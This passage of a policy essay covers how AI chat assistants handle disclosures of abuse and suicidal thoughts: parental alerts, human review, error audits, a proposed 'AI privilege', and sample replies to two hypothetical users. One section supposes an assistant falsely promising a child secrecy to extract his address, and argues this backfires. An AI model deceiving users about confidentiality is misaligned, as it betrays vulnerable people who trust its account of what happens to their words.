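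A version for minors could partly solve the problem of alerts reaching an abusive parent, because Marcus could choose his aunt to receive them. It would need stronger protections than the adult version. A man grooming a girl online could persuade her to name him, and he would then learn when she was at her lowest. A violent parent could also insist on being named. Checking the adult's identity would not be enough, because someone who would harm the child could still pass.

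A parent and teenager could choose a second adult together when they link their accounts. Both adults would normally get any alert, but if the teenager had described violence by the parent, only the second adult would. A loving parent would lose very little, but a controlling one would pick an ally, so teenagers would also need the option of a school counselor or a helpline that no parent can remove. Some parents would reasonably object that a company might tell a school about their child's suicidal thoughts before telling them, which is one reason to leave parents out of an alert only when teenagers say they are unsafe at home.

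### Narrow triggers, human review and published errors

A company can reduce false alarms by reporting only a few kinds of danger and having trained people check each case. OpenAI's parental alerts and police referrals both work roughly this way. John and colleagues propose a similar system for therapists, in which a clinic's own committee reviews a concern before anyone reports it. Clinicians could briefly delay a report if making it would endanger the client, but they would have to record their reasons and a supervisor would check them. The proposal includes no data on how well this would work.

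A short delay could help in a case like Marcus's. If he said he wanted to die and that his stepfather beat him, a reviewer could hold the alert while the assistant asked him which adult would be safe to contact. If he seemed likely to act within minutes, the reviewer would have to send an ambulance instead.

Narrow triggers miss any danger that isn't on the list, and abuse at home currently isn't on it. Human review means strangers read some very private messages, and a frightened parent may mind that almost as much as being reported.

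Users can't judge such a system unless the company publishes what it does. Childline's 2017/18 review gave the number of referrals, the reasons for them and the kinds of agency that received them. OpenAI has disclosed far less about its 200 or so police referrals in the summer of 2026. But a charity can also become less open. NSPCC's (2025) page of Childline statistics for 2024/25 gives 162,018 counseling sessions but no total for referrals.

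Counts of errors would be even more useful. A company can find some of its false alarms by asking the police or the parent what happened. Missed cases are harder to find. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned severe abuse, auditors who read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random would expect to find about one. They would find more by reading conversations that the software had rated just below the threshold, but they would still miss hints that the software did not recognize at all. Either audit means reading the messages of people who have done nothing to attract attention. Removing names first would help, as would asking users to volunteer their chats.

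### A legal privilege for AI conversations

In June 2025, during the dispute over the order to keep ChatGPT users' deleted chats, Sam Altman suggested that the law might need something like "AI privilege". He argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a doctor or lawyer. That September he wrote that OpenAI was lobbying for this protection, but that threats to someone's life or plans to harm others might still go to human reviewers.

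Privilege mainly limits what a court can use as evidence. It could stop the baby's father from using Dana's message in a custody case, but it would not by itself stop OpenAI from reporting her. A parent who mainly fears the child protection agency might therefore gain little from it.

The Supreme Court set out the best argument for privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), which protected conversations with licensed psychotherapists in federal courts. The Court reasoned that without privilege patients would say less, so much of the evidence that litigants wanted would never exist. The same could be true of chatbots. If Dana doesn't type her message because she fears a custody battle, she gets no advice and the court still has no evidence. The Court also suggested that privilege should give way when only disclosure could prevent serious harm.

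Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out in his dissent that many people get more comfort from their mothers than from a therapist, yet the law recognizes no privilege between mother and child. By this reasoning, people's habit of confiding in chatbots is not enough to justify a privilege. Therapists also have professional training, a license they can lose and legal duties to their patients, and ChatGPT has none of these. In return for a privilege, lawmakers could ask AI companies to accept some duties, such as limits on how they use what people confide.

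Another objection is that OpenAI would benefit. Privilege might make it harder for the company's opponents in lawsuits to obtain chats, which are the main evidence in cases such as the one brought by Adam Raine's parents. Giving the privilege to the user, or to the family after the user's death, could avoid this, because they could waive it and the company could not use it to protect itself. The question is harder for a living child, because a parent often decides whether to waive a child's privilege, and the child may have been talking about that parent.

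Privilege could also protect abusers, because a father's account of breaking his son's arm might be the only proof of how it happened. A narrower law could protect requests for help with parenting or mental health in civil cases but not criminal ones. Courts would then have to decide which messages were requests for help, and Dana could not know in advance whether hers would count.

### Why a false promise of secrecy fails

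All of these designs depend on an assistant telling the truth about them. It might seem worth lying to a child in danger, because the lie could save him. For example, a promise of secrecy might persuade Marcus to give his address, and a social worker could then get him out of the house.

But each report exposes the lie, because the family learns that somebody passed on what they typed. Suppose 100 people a month confide in an assistant that states its limits, and a false promise would raise this to 120. After three months, a reported user shows a journalist the promise, and for the next year only 80 people a month confide. The company has gained 60 disclosures and lost 240. To break even, it would have had to hide the lie for a year while still making reports. The loss would probably spread to other companies, since users can't easily tell an honest promise from a false one.

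Whatever its design, an assistant can promise only as much secrecy as its maker and the courts will allow, and it must describe those limits accurately. If it leaves out the exceptions when a user asks about them, the user will assume a promise that nobody made. It also must not exaggerate the risk, because telling every tired mother that it may have to report her will drive some of them away for no reason.

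To be honest about alerts, an assistant also needs up-to-date information. A model's information about its maker's policies may be months old, and OpenAI changed what triggers a parental alert several times between July and November 2026. When ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact parents, it may not have had information about the alerts. The company would need to tell the model the current rules and whether the account is linked to a parent's. If the model lacks this information, it should say so.

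### What an assistant might say to Dana and Marcus

The two messages below are illustrations. No company uses them, and nobody has tested them. They are meant for an American service with rules like OpenAI's in November 2026.

Suppose Dana writes that her baby won't stop crying, and asks whether the assistant will call the police if she says something bad.

> If you're worried about what you might do, put him on his back in his crib, close the door and sit in another room for ten minutes. It's safe to let him cry. Never shake him, even for a moment. Is there anyone you could wake up to take over? I can't call the police, but this chat isn't completely private. Software checks conversations, and the company's staff can read some of them and contact the police if they think someone is in immediate danger. That rule isn't meant for parents who are exhausted and asking for help, but I can't promise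 how a reviewer would see it. A court could also order the company to hand over a chat. You don't have to tell me any more to get help. The National Maternal Mental Health Hotline is open all night at 1-833-852-6262. You can ask what they would have to report before you give your name.

The safety advice comes first so that Dana has it even if the next paragraph frightens her into closing the app. The advice doesn't depend on her admitting anything.

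Marcus asks whether it is normal for a stepfather to hit someone with a belt.

> It's not okay for him to hit you with a belt, and it isn't your fault. If you're badly hurt, or scared about what will happen tonight, call 911. Before you tell me more, you should know who could find out. If your account is linked to a parent's, the company may alert them if it thinks you might seriously hurt yourself or someone else, or have an eating disorder. It doesn't send that alert just because someone hurt you. You can check for a link in Settings, under Parental controls. People at the company can read some chats and may call the police if someone's life is in danger. Anyone who can unlock your phone might see this chat too. I can't make him stop, but I can help you tell someone who can help. A teacher or school counselor would have to report it, and we could work out what to say to them. Or you could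 call Childhelp first, at 1-800-422-4453, and ask what they'd have to pass on before you give your name.

The second paragraph gives Marcus a reason to hide any thoughts of suicide. The company could make an alert less frightening by letting him choose his aunt to receive it.
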